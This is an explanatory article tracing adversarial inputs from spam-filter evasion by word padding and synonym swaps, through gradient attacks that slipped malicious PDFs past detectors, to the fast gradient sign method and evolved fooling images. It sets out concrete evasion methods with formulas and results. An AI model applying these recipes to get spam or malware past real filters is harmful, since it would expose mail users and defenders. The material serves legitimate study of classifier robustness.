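# Generating adversarial text and images to fool neural networks

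## What an adversarial input is, and the work on spam filters before 2013

An adversarial input is one designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known kind is a photograph with a faint pattern added, so that a person still sees the same object but the model assigns the photograph to a different class. An older kind is a spam email padded with harmless words to get past a filter. Most adversarial inputs are made by altering an input that the model handled correctly. Researchers call the altered version an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original the perturbation.

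People who work in computer security usually call this evasion. The attacker changes only the input to a trained model, whereas in a poisoning attack the attacker tampers with the data from which the model learns. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a reference vocabulary for these attacks and released a new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, on 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December. It is cited here as Hamin (2026), after the one of its five authors named in its catalogue data. The draft uses "SI" where nearly everyone else writes AI, and NIST (2026) spells this out as "Super Intelligence" in its announcement. The draft sorts attacks by the type of learning method, by the stage of the model's life at which they occur, and by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Its keywords include evasion, data poisoning, privacy breach and abuse,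 and evasion belongs to the stage after training. An earlier edition classed evasion, poisoning and privacy breaches as attacks on "predictive" systems and gave generative systems a separate branch, according to CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*. The new draft concentrates on agentic systems, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves.

### Scores, losses and gradients

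A classifier takes a list of numbers, $x$, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and passes the results through a simple curved function. The last layer produces one score per class. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "bird" become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

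The loss is a single number that measures how wrong this output is. For classifiers, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class. The loss here is about 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a bird.

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights, and for that the computer needs to know how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Backpropagation supplies the answer. It starts at the loss and works backwards through the layers, applying the chain rule of calculus at each one. Suppose the first layer computes $z = Wx + b$. Once the backward pass has reached $z$, two different gradients are each one multiplication away:

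$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x^{T} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = W^{T}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

Ordinary training uses the weight gradient but not the input gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each number in the input rises. An attacker can use the input gradient to change the input while holding the weights fixed, moving it in whatever direction raises the loss for the correct class or lowers it for a wrong class she has picked.

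### Why a pixel can move a little and a word cannot

A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels enters a classifier as 784 numbers. Each is a whole-number brightness from 0 to 255, which programmers usually divide by 255 to get a value between 0 and 1. One step of brightness is then about 0.004, which is too small for anyone to see. Because the steps are so small, an attacker can follow the gradient as if brightness were continuous and round off at the end.

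Sentences are harder to work with. A typical model has a fixed vocabulary of, say, 10,000 words, and represents word number 417 as a one-hot vector of 10,000 entries, where the 417th is 1 and the rest are 0. The network multiplies this vector by a table with one row per word, which picks out that word's row. This row, often a few hundred numbers long, is the word's embedding. Training adjusts the rows, and words that people use in similar ways tend to end up with similar rows.

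Backpropagation also gives an input gradient for text, with one value for each number in a word's embedding. But if an attacker changes every number in the embedding of "good" by 0.004, the result matches no word, so she cannot type it into an email. She has to switch to another word's embedding, and a reader will see the new word. Every such switch is the same size when measured on one-hot vectors, because one entry falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1, whether "good" becomes "fine" or "gravel". The calculation used to measure how much an attacker has disturbed a picture is therefore almost useless for measuring how much she has disturbed a sentence.

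A recurrent network processes such vectors one at a time and carries a running list of numbers from each step to the next. Researchers first fooled this type of network with word sequences in 2016.

### Measuring the change and describing the attacker

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm. If an image has four pixels, one attacker might add 0.1 to every pixel and another might add 0.2 to just one. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels, so it is 4 for the first attacker and 1 for the second. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, which is 0.2 for both (for the first, the square root of 4 × 0.01). The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, which is 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second. A limit on L-infinity therefore permits small changes to every pixel, while a limit on L0 permits large changes to a few pixels. Some of the early work uses the L1 norm, the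 sum of the absolute changes, which is 0.4 for the first attacker and 0.2 for the second.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the weights and often can only send inputs and see the outputs. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) place grey-box attacks between these two and point out that even a black-box attacker always knows something about the model. For example, someone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and if it classifies animals, that it was trained on pictures of animals.

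An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce the wrong class the attacker chose. (Biggio and Roli write "error-generic" and "error-specific", because security researchers had already used "targeted" for attacks aimed at particular users or samples.) Transfer is the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. A black-box attacker can use it by training a substitute model, usually called a surrogate, using its gradients to make adversarial examples, and sending those to the target.

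Adversarial inputs are unrelated to generative adversarial networks, despite the similar name. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. The two train against each other to produce a good image generator, whereas an adversarial input is meant to make a finished model err.

### Good words and bad words, 2003 to 2005

Spam filters were the first learning systems to face determined opponents on a large scale, and for a while the filters seemed to be ahead. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. He wrote that spammers could get past it only by using more good words or fewer bad ones.

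His filter was of the type called naive Bayes, which estimates from past mail how much more often each word turns up in spam than in legitimate messages. For a new message it adds up the evidence:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legit}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

The filter adds up a score for each word and marks the message as spam if the total exceeds a threshold. A word's score doesn't depend on the words around it, so a word typical of legitimate mail lowers the total by the same amount even in a meaningless list at the end of an advertisement.

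John Graham-Cumming, who had written a naive Bayes mail sorter, showed at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004 how to automatically find words that, added to a spam, get it past a learning filter. He sent himself some 10,000 mails and used a second learning program to work out from the results which words worked. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, thought this too much effort for one victim but possibly worthwhile against a large group sharing one filter. A variant that took less effort was to collect the uncommon words that appeared near a person's email address on the web. Graham-Cumming tried this on his own address and reported in a mailing-list post, *spam classification breaker* (2004), that around 40% of the words were "pure ham", ham meaning legitimate mail. He found this variant practical but less effective than the first method.

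Padding worked much better against some filters than others. Wittel and Wu added between 10 and 400 words to one very short spam message, making 1,000 versions at each length. When they added 100 common English words, the filter SpamBayes passed 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate and classified the rest as unsure. When they added 100 words drawn at random from a dictionary, it passed none but classified 978 as unsure. A second filter, CRM114, caught every message in both series.

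Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled the contest between spammer and filter as a formal game. The spammer incurs a penalty for each change to a message and earns a fixed reward for each spam that gets through, so the spammer looks for the changes with the smallest total penalty that bring the filter's score below the threshold. If the spammer can only add words, the best strategy is to add the most innocent-looking ones first. They tested this on 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list, with penalties that allowed 20 added words per spam. A naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spams before the attack and all 481 after it.

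Dalvi and colleagues also tried a rule much closer to later attacks on language models: the spammer could not add words, but could replace up to 20 with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. The filter then missed 408 spam messages. They also built a filter that worked out which messages an optimal spammer would have altered and how. It missed 93 spam messages under the word-adding attack and 164 under the synonym attack. These are large improvements, but the spammer did not know that the filter had changed, and the filter's designers knew his costs exactly. When the two sides kept taking turns to adapt, they never settled. Words that the spammer overused stopped counting as signs of legitimate email, so he dropped them, and they became signs of legitimate email again. As a result, the filter's performance swung between two values.

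The spammer in this game also knew every parameter of the filter, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). Their attacker can only send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocks. She starts with a legitimate message that gets through and a spam message that does not. She then makes the legitimate message more like the spam, removing one difference at a time and keeping each edit that the filter still lets through. When she can't remove any single difference, she tries replacing two of the remaining ones with one new one. Lowd and Meek proved that against a linear filter (one that, like naive Bayes, adds up a fixed weight per word), the resulting message differs from the spam by at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to get through, provided that every change counts equally.

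In practice it did better than that. They trained two linear filters, naive Bayes and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand, and gave the attacker a list of 23,000 English words. The median disguise took 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against the maximum entropy model. More than half of the disguises were within 17% of the optimum. The attacker needed a median of 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against the maximum entropy model. With a list of only the 1,000 most common words, the number of test messages fell to 25,000 and 10,000, while the disguises grew to 34 and 12 words. These figures exclude the runs, 16% and 28% of the total, in which the attacker never found a first word whose change made any difference.

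### The gradient attack of 2013

In a linear classifier each feature has one fixed weight, so an attacker needs to learn the weights only once. Many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer, because the effect of each feature depends on all the others. Biggio and Roli recount that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files in 2013, got only 0.025% of the files past it, and credited its nonlinearity. But they had in effect designed that attack for linear classifiers. The same year, both men co-wrote *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013), which showed how to attack nonlinear classifiers properly.

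Let $g(x)$ be the classifier's score, positive for "malicious" and negative for "legitimate", and let $x_0$ be the malicious file the attacker starts from. She looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x}\; g(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x, x_0) \le d_{\max}$$

where $d$ measures the size of the change and $d_{\max}$ is her budget. The formula does not ask for the smallest change that crosses the boundary. It asks for the most confidently wrong answer the budget will buy, since a defender could catch a sample that only just crosses by shifting the threshold a little. To solve it, the attacker computes the gradient of $g$ at the current point, takes a small step downhill, moves back to the edge of the permitted region if she has overshot it, and repeats until the score stops falling.

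For a network with one hidden layer, Biggio and colleagues wrote the gradient out:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g\,(1-g)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_k(1-\delta_k)\,v_{ki}$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the output of hidden unit $k$, $v_{ki}$ the weight from input $i$ to that unit, and $w_k$ the weight from the unit to the output. (In this formula $g$ runs from 0 to 1.) Where the network is very sure of itself, $g(1-g)$ is close to zero and the attacker has hardly any slope to follow. They therefore added a second term, which they called mimicry, that pulls the search towards known legitimate samples $x_i$:

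$$F(x) = g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

The function $k$ is large when $x$ is near a legitimate sample, $h$ sets the distance that counts as near, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight this nearness gets.

They illustrated the method on handwritten digits, altering a "3" so that a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin it can, would classify it as a "7". They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels, equivalent to switching about twenty pixels from black to white, but did not try to hide it. Without mimicry, the altered "3" looked only faintly like a "7", but the classifier still classified it as one. With mimicry, it looked like a blend of the two digits.

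The serious test was on PDF malware detectors that counted about 100 structural keywords in each file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removal tends to corrupt the file. Between 5 and 10 additions got nearly every malicious file past a linear support vector machine. Nonlinear ones took somewhat more additions to evade. The neural networks seemed much harder to evade than either, but evasion rose sharply when the mimicry term was added to the attack. The networks were flat around many of the malicious files, so the gradient search without that term had stopped almost where it began. An attack's failure for that reason is little evidence that the classifier is safe. An attacker who lacked the real detector, but trained a surrogate on 100 files labelled by querying it, did only slightly worse than one who knew everything.

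Keyword counts are whole numbers, so, like words, they can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Biggio and colleagues suggested considering only neighbouring inputs that can exist and choosing the one whose difference from the current input best aligns with the gradient.

Researchers disagree about who discovered adversarial examples. Biggio and colleagues presented their paper in Prague in September 2013. The paper that made the subject famous, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, appeared that December and dealt with deep networks for images. Biggio and Roli, who have a stake in the question, object to histories that begin with Szegedy's paper and trace the field back to 2004, but they also describe the two findings as parallel discoveries. They credit the September paper with the first adversarial digits against nonlinear algorithms. This is not quite right, since the classifier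 in the digit experiment was linear and the nonlinear ones were the PDF detectors. On the published record, though, Biggio and colleagues were the first to evade nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks, by following the input gradient, and they also had an early form of transfer. Szegedy and colleagues were the first to fool deep image networks and the first to use changes too small to see. They were studying what the networks had learned, not looking for an attack, and expected that changing a network's answer would take some visible change to the object in the picture.

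## 2013 and 2014: the first images made to fool deep networks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, released in December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that for every image they tried, they could find another that a person could hardly tell from it and that the network got wrong. This contradicted a belief that few researchers had thought to test, that a network which classifies a training image $x$ correctly will also be right about every image within some small distance of $x$. The belief seemed safe, since researchers hoped that a deep network could even recognise an object from an unfamiliar angle, when the new photograph might share hardly any pixel values with the ones in the training set.

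Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper. His earliest record of Szegedy's finding is an email from 2012. He suggests that such errors had drawn little interest before because, until about 2013, image classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary pictures. ICLR (2024), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper in 2014, named it runner-up for its first Test of Time award.

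### Searching for the smallest change

Biggio and colleagues had fixed the size of the change. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong answer and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. Let $x$ be an image of $m$ numbers between 0 and 1, $f$ the class that the network assigns, and $l$ the wrong class the attacker wants. She looks for the perturbation $r$ that solves

$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

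The second condition keeps every pixel within the legal range. The first is the awkward one, because a class label flips all at once and so gives the search no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

$$\text{minimize } c\,\|r\| + \text{loss}(x+r,\, l) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The loss is low when the network gives the wrong class $l$ a high probability, and $c$ sets how heavily distortion is penalized. If $c is too high, the solution leaves the image almost unchanged and the attack fails. If $c$ is too low, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than it needs to. The attacker therefore solves the problem repeatedly with different values of $c$, a procedure called a line search. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) suggests doing this by bisection, which starts with one value that works and one that fails,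 tries the midpoint, and keeps halving the gap.

For each value of $c$ they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that uses a short record of recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing. This takes fewer steps than following the gradient alone. L-BFGS is impractical for training a network with hundreds of millions of weights, but here the weights are fixed and only the pixels vary. Tabacof and Valle (2015) rebuilt the attack in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, with 784 unknowns for a handwritten digit and 146,523 for a colour photograph. The result is approximate because the loss of a deep network has many local minima and L-BFGS finds only one, so a smaller successful change may exist.

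The main target was AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, which had about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. AlexNet is a convolutional network, meaning that its early layers slide the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the square root of the average squared change per pixel. It averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. In the examples they printed, AlexNet classified every altered picture as an ostrich.

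They also attacked classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. An average distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy on the altered digits to 0%. The search ran until it found a failure, so that figure means little without a comparison to random noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hard for a person to read. The network still classified 51% of them correctly, so the direction of the change evidently mattered far more than its size.

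### The first measurements of transfer

Biggio and colleagues had already fooled a detector using a surrogate trained on its outputs. Szegedy and colleagues tried a seemingly harder attack, in which they made adversarial digits for one model and gave them, unaltered, to others that had had no contact with it. Three of their six models were linear softmax classifiers that differed only in how strongly training penalized large weights. Two were networks with two hidden layers, of 100 or 200 units each, and the sixth put a softmax classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. Each row of the table gives the error rates, in per cent, on digits made for one model.

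| Made for | Linear, weak penalty | Linear, medium | Linear, strong | Layers of 100 | Layers of 200 | Autoencoder | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| Linear, strong | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
| Layers of 100 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
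| Layers of 200 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |
| Random noise | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Adversarial examples did transfer between models in this paper, but much less than the frequent citations of this finding suggest. Of the 30 pairings of different models, 13 gave error rates below 20%. Some of the higher rates are also weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. The strongly penalised linear classifier got about 20% of ordinary test digits wrong, so its error rate of 22.7% on adversarial digits made for another model is close to normal. The digits made for that same classifier transferred best, but they were also the most distorted.

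Next they split the training digits into two halves of 30,000 and trained separate networks on each. Digits altered to fool a network trained on one half also fooled a differently shaped network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, and a network trained on the other half 5.9% of the time. Scaling the same perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1 raised those rates to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size caused errors on fewer than 3% of digits. So the perturbations affected all these networks, but at their original size they were often too small to cause errors.

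Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the errors were not specific to one model or training set. They suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of very low probability, so random sampling around an image almost never finds one, but that they lie close to practically every image, as the rational numbers lie close to every real number. They also calculated, layer by layer, an upper limit on how much a network could magnify a change in its input. Small limits would have ruled out adversarial examples, but the limits were large, so the result was inconclusive. Surviving slides from a Carnegie Mellon reading group in November 2014, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, call this "not very persuasive as an answer". David Choi, a member of the group, wondered whether the effect might be a general feature of spaces with very many dimensions.

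### Many small pushes in the same direction

A month later, two of the paper's authors argued for something close to Choi's guess. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began with the simplest possible case, a linear classifier with one weight per pixel. If the attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$ to the image, the score becomes

$$w^{T}(x + \eta) = w^{T}x + w^{T}\eta$$

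Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. She can raise the score most by adding $\epsilon$ to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting $\epsilon$ from every pixel with a negative weight, which gives the change $\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. Each of these changes raises the score, so with $n$ pixels and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. This increase grows with $n$, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

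An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Suppose every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05 and $\epsilon$ is 0.25. If the attacker adds $\epsilon$ to the pixels with positive weights and subtracts it from the rest, each pixel raises the score by 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, for a total of 9.8. If the attacker instead chooses the sign of each change at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.0125 × √784 = 0.35. The two perturbations have the same size by every norm in use. In a two-class classifier, a score of −5 corresponds to a probability of 0.7%. The random perturbation would typically raise that to 0.9% at most, while the one matched to the weights raises it to 99.2%.

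The advantage of aligned changes over random ones is the square root of the number of pixel values, so it is 28 for a digit and about 383 for a photograph with 146,523 values. This accounts for what Szegedy and colleagues had seen with Gaussian noise. The argument assumes that the average weight stays the same size as pixels are added, but then the ordinary score $w^{T}x$ can grow too. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the formal argument unconvincing and proposes another explanation, based on how close the class boundary lies to the data.

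A deep network is not a linear classifier, of course. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is near enough to one. The most common unit in such networks, the ReLU, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of ReLUs is made of flat pieces joined at creases. Maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, also give flat pieces. Engineers choose such units on purpose, because networks built from them are easy to train. Within one flat piece the loss $J$ changes in proportion to the input, and the best perturbation with no entry larger than $\epsilon$ follows from the same reasoning as before, with the input gradient in place of the weights:

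$$\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $y$ is the correct class. This is the fast gradient sign method. The attacker runs the image through the network once, runs backpropagation once to get the input gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, multiplies by $\epsilon$ and adds the result to the image. For a targeted attack, she computes the loss for the class she wants and subtracts the scaled signs instead of adding them. Unlike the L-BFGS attack, the method does not repeatedly optimise to find the smallest change that works.

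The paper's illustration became the best-known picture in the field. GoogLeNet, a later ImageNet network, classified a photograph of a panda correctly with about 60% confidence. After one step with $\epsilon$ = 0.007, it classified the result as a gibbon with 99% confidence. According to Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the change exists only in the high-precision numbers fed to the network. It is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture, so saving the altered panda as an ordinary image file would produce the original image.

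On MNIST the step was much larger. A change of 0.25 to every pixel is about four times the distortion that L-BFGS needed, and it shows as a grey pattern over the digit, so the error rates from the two attacks can't be compared directly. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the size on the grounds that an MNIST pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow explained why he preferred to limit the largest change to any one pixel. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel doesn't change which digit an image shows, but it has an L2 norm of 4.8, while one 4 and one 9 in the dataset are only 2.83 apart. An L2 limit loose enough to allow the noise would therefore let an attacker turn that 4 into that 9. Measured by the largest change to any pixel, the closest two images of different digits are 0.76 apart, well above the 0.3 limit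 on the noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results for single-step attacks:

| Model | Data | Step $\epsilon$ | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
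| Generatively trained network | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| Radial-basis network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The linear classifier did worst, which counts against the view that deep networks are fooled because of their great complexity. The method was derived by treating the network as linear, so the fact that it works so well on deep networks supports the linear view. It does not prove that view, because an attack that follows the gradient can also succeed on a curved surface, as long as the curve is gentle over the length of one step.

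The last three rows show tests of rival explanations. Averaging twelve networks trained from different random starts barely helped, though it should have removed adversarial examples if they came from the quirks of individual networks. Even when the attacker computed the gradient for only one of the twelve, their average was wrong on 87.9% of the digits.

Another hypothesis was that networks are fooled because they learn only to tell classes apart, and that a network that also learned what real digits look like would resist adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model trained on the joint distribution of images and labels. It misclassified 0.88% of clean digits and 97.5% of adversarial ones. They said that some other kind of generative training might still help.

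Only the radial-basis network behaved differently. It was wrong on more than half of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits. Its units respond to inputs near a stored point, and their response fades with distance in every direction, so the network has low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. However, it also generalises poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper networks with enough of this quality to resist the attack, none could fit the training data well. In their view, the near-linear behaviour that makes networks easy to train also makes them easy to fool. Because the new attack was fast, they could try to make a network more resistant by training it on fresh adversarial examples as it learned.

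### Rare pockets or broad directions

The two papers share two authors but describe the locations of adversarial examples in opposite ways. The 2013 paper describes them as scattered pockets that a careful search can find but random sampling can't. According to the 2014 paper, they fill broad regions, and any perturbation that points even partly along the gradient will fool the network if it is large enough.

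To show this, Goodfellow and colleagues altered an image of a handwritten 4 by varying amounts, both in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method and in the opposite direction, and recorded the network's score for each of the ten digits. The scores changed nearly linearly with the size of the alteration. The network classified the image correctly only when the alteration was small, and gave wrong answers over long, unbroken ranges of larger alterations.

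The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Random noise almost never points along the gradient, as the coin-toss example shows, so adversarial examples can be very hard to find by chance and still fill large regions of the input space. The 2013 paper observed that they are hard to find by chance and inferred that they lie in pockets. Its own scaling experiment is evidence against that inference, because perturbations nearly twice as large fooled more networks, whereas a perturbation that worked only at one precise point should have stopped working when it was enlarged.

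Tabacof and Valle tested directly whether adversarial images are isolated points or lie in broad regions. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, added random noise to every image at many different strengths, and checked whether the class changed. They needed considerably stronger noise to get completely out of a wrongly classified region than the perturbation that had led into it, which is hard to reconcile with isolated points. But clean images withstood noise far better than adversarial ones, so the wrongly classified regions are less solid than the correctly classified ones. The evidence favours broad regions with rougher edges than the linear explanation implies.

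Broad regions would explain why one network's adversarial examples often fool another, but not why the second network so often assigns them the same wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier and therefore make the same mistakes. They made adversarial digits for a deep maxout network and tested the ones that fooled it on two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial-basis network. The softmax classifier assigned the same wrong class as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, and the radial-basis network 16.0%.

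Those figures partly reflect how often each model is wrong. Among the digits that both models got wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine other digits, the two would agree about 11% of the time. The deep network seems to have a lot in common with a linear one.

The radial-basis network complicates the linear explanation. It was supposed to be the nonlinear comparison, but by the same measure it agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time and with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this to mean that it has a strong linear component of its own. The experiment doesn't exclude a plainer possibility, which is that some digits look alike, so any competent classifier that misreads a 4 will tend to call it a 9. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that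 their hypothesis doesn't explain all of the maxout network's mistakes or all of the mistakes that carry over between models. They claimed that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer, and the results on MNIST support that claim.

### Images that look like nothing

A person can still recognise the object in an adversarial example. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, published in the same month as Goodfellow's paper, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) described the reverse, pictures that a network classifies as an object with near certainty but in which a person sees none. They called these fooling images and discovered them by accident while trying to evolve recognisable pictures.

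Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. It keeps an archive of the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step it picks an image from the archive at random, alters it randomly, and runs the result through the network. If the new image scores higher for any class than the archived one, it replaces that image. One run can therefore evolve images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes together, and an image that scores poorly as a lizard may score well as a bagel.

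"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" used two ways of encoding an image. In the direct encoding, each pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and mutate independently, so the results look like television static. In the indirect encoding, an evolutionary algorithm evolves a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network, that takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. Its units compute functions such as sines and bell curves. Passing the horizontal position through a bell curve makes the image symmetrical from left to right, and a sine makes it repeat, so one mutation can change the whole picture in a coordinated way. Users of the website PicBreeder had already bred recognisable pictures with this encoding.

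On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, and none of the images looked like handwritten digits. On ImageNet, the direct encoding reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although for 45 classes it produced static that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations, slightly above the network's median of 86.7% on real photographs that it classified correctly.

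Many of the indirectly encoded images contain some feature of the class, often repeated many times, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the copies, the network's confidence usually fell a little, which suggests that it added up evidence from the parts and made little use of how they fit together. A spam filter that adds up words can be misled in a similar way.

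Their third method was gradient ascent. They started from the average of all ImageNet pictures with a little noise added, computed the gradient of one class's probability with respect to the pixels, and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise that probability until it reached 99.99%. The images were again mostly unrecognisable. When they also shrank the pixel values slightly at each step to discourage extreme colours, the pictures became easier to recognise and the average confidence fell to 98.6%.

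Fooling images also transfer between networks to a limited extent. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) reports that two copies of the ImageNet network that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images evolved on either one, but both were at least 99% confident for only 6.1%. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which are built differently, the top label matched for 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet and 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet, far above chance with 1,000 classes. Averaging three differently built networks did not prevent fooling. Evolution still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes.

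Nguyen and colleagues also tried teaching networks to recognise the images. They added a class for fooling images, retrained, evolved new images against the retrained network, and repeated this up to 15 times on MNIST. Evolution kept producing images that fooled the network, usually with a median confidence above 97%. On ImageNet, however, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network had probably learned to spot the style of the encoding, because it also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures into the new class. Images made by another method might still have fooled it.

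Nguyen and colleagues called their images unrecognizable but did not test this on people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 48 of the indirectly encoded images to 200 people. For each image, people chose between the network's label and one picked at random from the labels of the other images. They chose the network's label 74% of the time. When they could choose among all 48 labels, 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

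That last figure misled many readers, because a person needed only two matches out of 48 to be counted in it. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found that the average person had matched the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected from guessing. They then made the choice harder. For an image of a glowing orange curve, which the network classified as a volcano, they offered volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp. Across ten such images, agreement fell to 28.5%, with 25% expected from guessing. A few of the images, such as one of a chain-link fence, do look like what the network classified them as. For most, people can only use a colour or a curve to rule out implausible answers.

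### How little a fooling image needs

Nguyen and colleagues attributed the effect to the way classifiers learn. A classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, including vast regions that contain no real photographs. An image can be far from every photograph of a starfish and still be deep inside the starfish region, where the classifier's confidence is high. They suggested that a model that also estimated how probable an image is might be harder to fool. The generatively trained network's failure on 97.5% of adversarial digits is discouraging, but that was a different test because it used slightly altered real digits.

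Goodfellow and colleagues agreed about the empty regions but thought the evolution was unnecessary. They argued that a linear model grows more confident the further an input lies from the data, so almost any input far enough away will fool it. They drew 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. A maxout network trained on MNIST made errors on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A linear softmax classifier made errors on 59.8%, so the problem is not limited to deep networks. The radial-basis network made no errors. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) later proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that networks built from ReLUs almost always give high confidence far from their training data.

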